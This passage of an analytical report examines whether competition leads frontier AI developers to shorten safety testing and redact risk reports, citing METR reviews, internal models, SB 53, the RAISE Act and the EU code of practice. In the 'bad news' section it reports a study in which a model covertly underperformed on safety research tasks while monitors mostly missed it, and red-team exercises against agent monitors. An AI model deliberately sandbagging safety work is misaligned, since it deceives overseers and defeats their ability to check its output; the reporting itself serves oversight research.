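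METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers could not tell 1.97 from 1.2, just as they cannot tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one when a bank test publishes only passes and failures.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

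No public evidence shows that competition caused the August wording. Crossing the threshold brings extra duties, including outside review of any heavily redacted report, and these alone give a company reason to be cautious about declaring that it has crossed. The later change may be partly due to METR's review, new evidence or the legal risk of misleading investors.

#### Models that stay inside the company

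Mills (November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* to describe unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

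A company that holds back its best model is resisting competitive pressure, at least in the product market, but it may still use the model to speed up its own research. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so the public may know least about the most powerful models.

Anthropic's policy covers part of this gap. The company itself decides whether an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. If it decides that one could, it must publish an analysis of those risks within 30 days.

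### Bad news that developers let out

In November 2026, when competition was at least as close as in 2025, OpenAI published an unflattering paper about one of its leading models. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, compared with about 16 per cent when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, and the company did not find its exact cause.

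Developers have also let outsiders publish criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities.

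Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models for a joint report on the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside an AI company. Each company could approve which non-public evidence about it the report included, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Taking part together may have made it easier for the companies to be candid, because a company that reveals a weakness alone risks looking worse than rivals with the same weakness.

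These examples show that developers sometimes publish bad news even in a close race. They are weaker evidence about how much of it gets out, because outsiders cannot count the results that stayed private. Developers may also gain from admitting some flaws, since an honest account can attract safety researchers and win customers' trust, especially if rivals probably have the same flaw.

### What the law requires whatever rivals do

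GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Under these laws, a developer must still report even if a rival has been careless.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties:

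- They must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- When they release a new model, or earlier, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large developer that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

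The law's main exception lets a developer redact trade secrets, or details that would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic could therefore probably defend some redactions made to keep secrets from rivals, even under a legal duty to publish.

SB 53 also sets no minimum length or standard for tests. A developer can test a model for three days if its framework allows that, and it can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes it harder to release a model and report on it three weeks later, as Google did in 2025, but does little to prevent rushed tests.

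New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has broadly similar rules for large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess their most advanced models and send a report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. They can send the full report up to 15 business days late if they act in good faith and supply an interim one. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

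The public may see much less than the AI Office does, because developers need to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code therefore works somewhat like the confidential channel in Ding's model. Regulators learn about a hazard without rivals learning how advanced the developer is, but customers also learn less.

Developers keep these legal duties separate from their voluntary promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements, while its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate documents. Either company could therefore relax a voluntary promise because of a rival and still comply with the law.

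### Separating competition from other causes

Competition is only one possible reason for shorter tests and less detailed reports. Another is that developers release models more often. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had tested it for six months, as OpenAI tested GPT-4, the model would probably have been out of date before its release. When each model differs less from the last, testers can reuse more of their earlier work. Competition may be one reason for the faster releases, but better tools and AI's growing help with research would speed them up too.

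Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Cause | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Testing falls when a rival has just launched a strong model | Testing in quieter months |
| More frequent releases | Fewer days of testing for each model | Total testing over a year |
| Better tools | Fewer days of testing | The number of tests and the share of problems found |
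| Legal risk | What the developer publishes, mainly when a new law applies | Tests that the law does not mention |

Comparing countries can help isolate the effect of law. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* finds that, relative to the United States, developers delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. The same companies competed with each other in both places, so competition probably does not explain the gap. Differences in law are a more likely explanation, though market size may matter too. Researchers could similarly check whether developers covered by SB 53 began publishing safety reports more promptly in January 2026 while smaller developers did not.

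To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare releases from the same company. For each release, they would need to know when the final version was ready, how many tests and staff hours it received, when the report appeared and whether a rival had recently launched something better. Surprise launches would be the most useful, because a developer that expects a rival's launch may change its plans months earlier. Suppose a company usually runs 600 tests over 30 days but takes only 10 days after a surprise launch. If it still runs 600 comparable tests, its tools or staffing probably made up for the lost time, but if it runs only 200, it has cut its testing.

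Readers could learn even more from the dates on which testers found problems. Suppose testers find eight serious problems in the first week and four in the second, and the company then releases the model. If the number had kept halving each week, further testing would have found about four more (2 + 1 + ½ + …). If they had found eight in the first week and none in the second, stopping after two weeks would be much less worrying. Developers rarely publish such records, but they could give them to an outside reviewer without telling rivals how they build their models.
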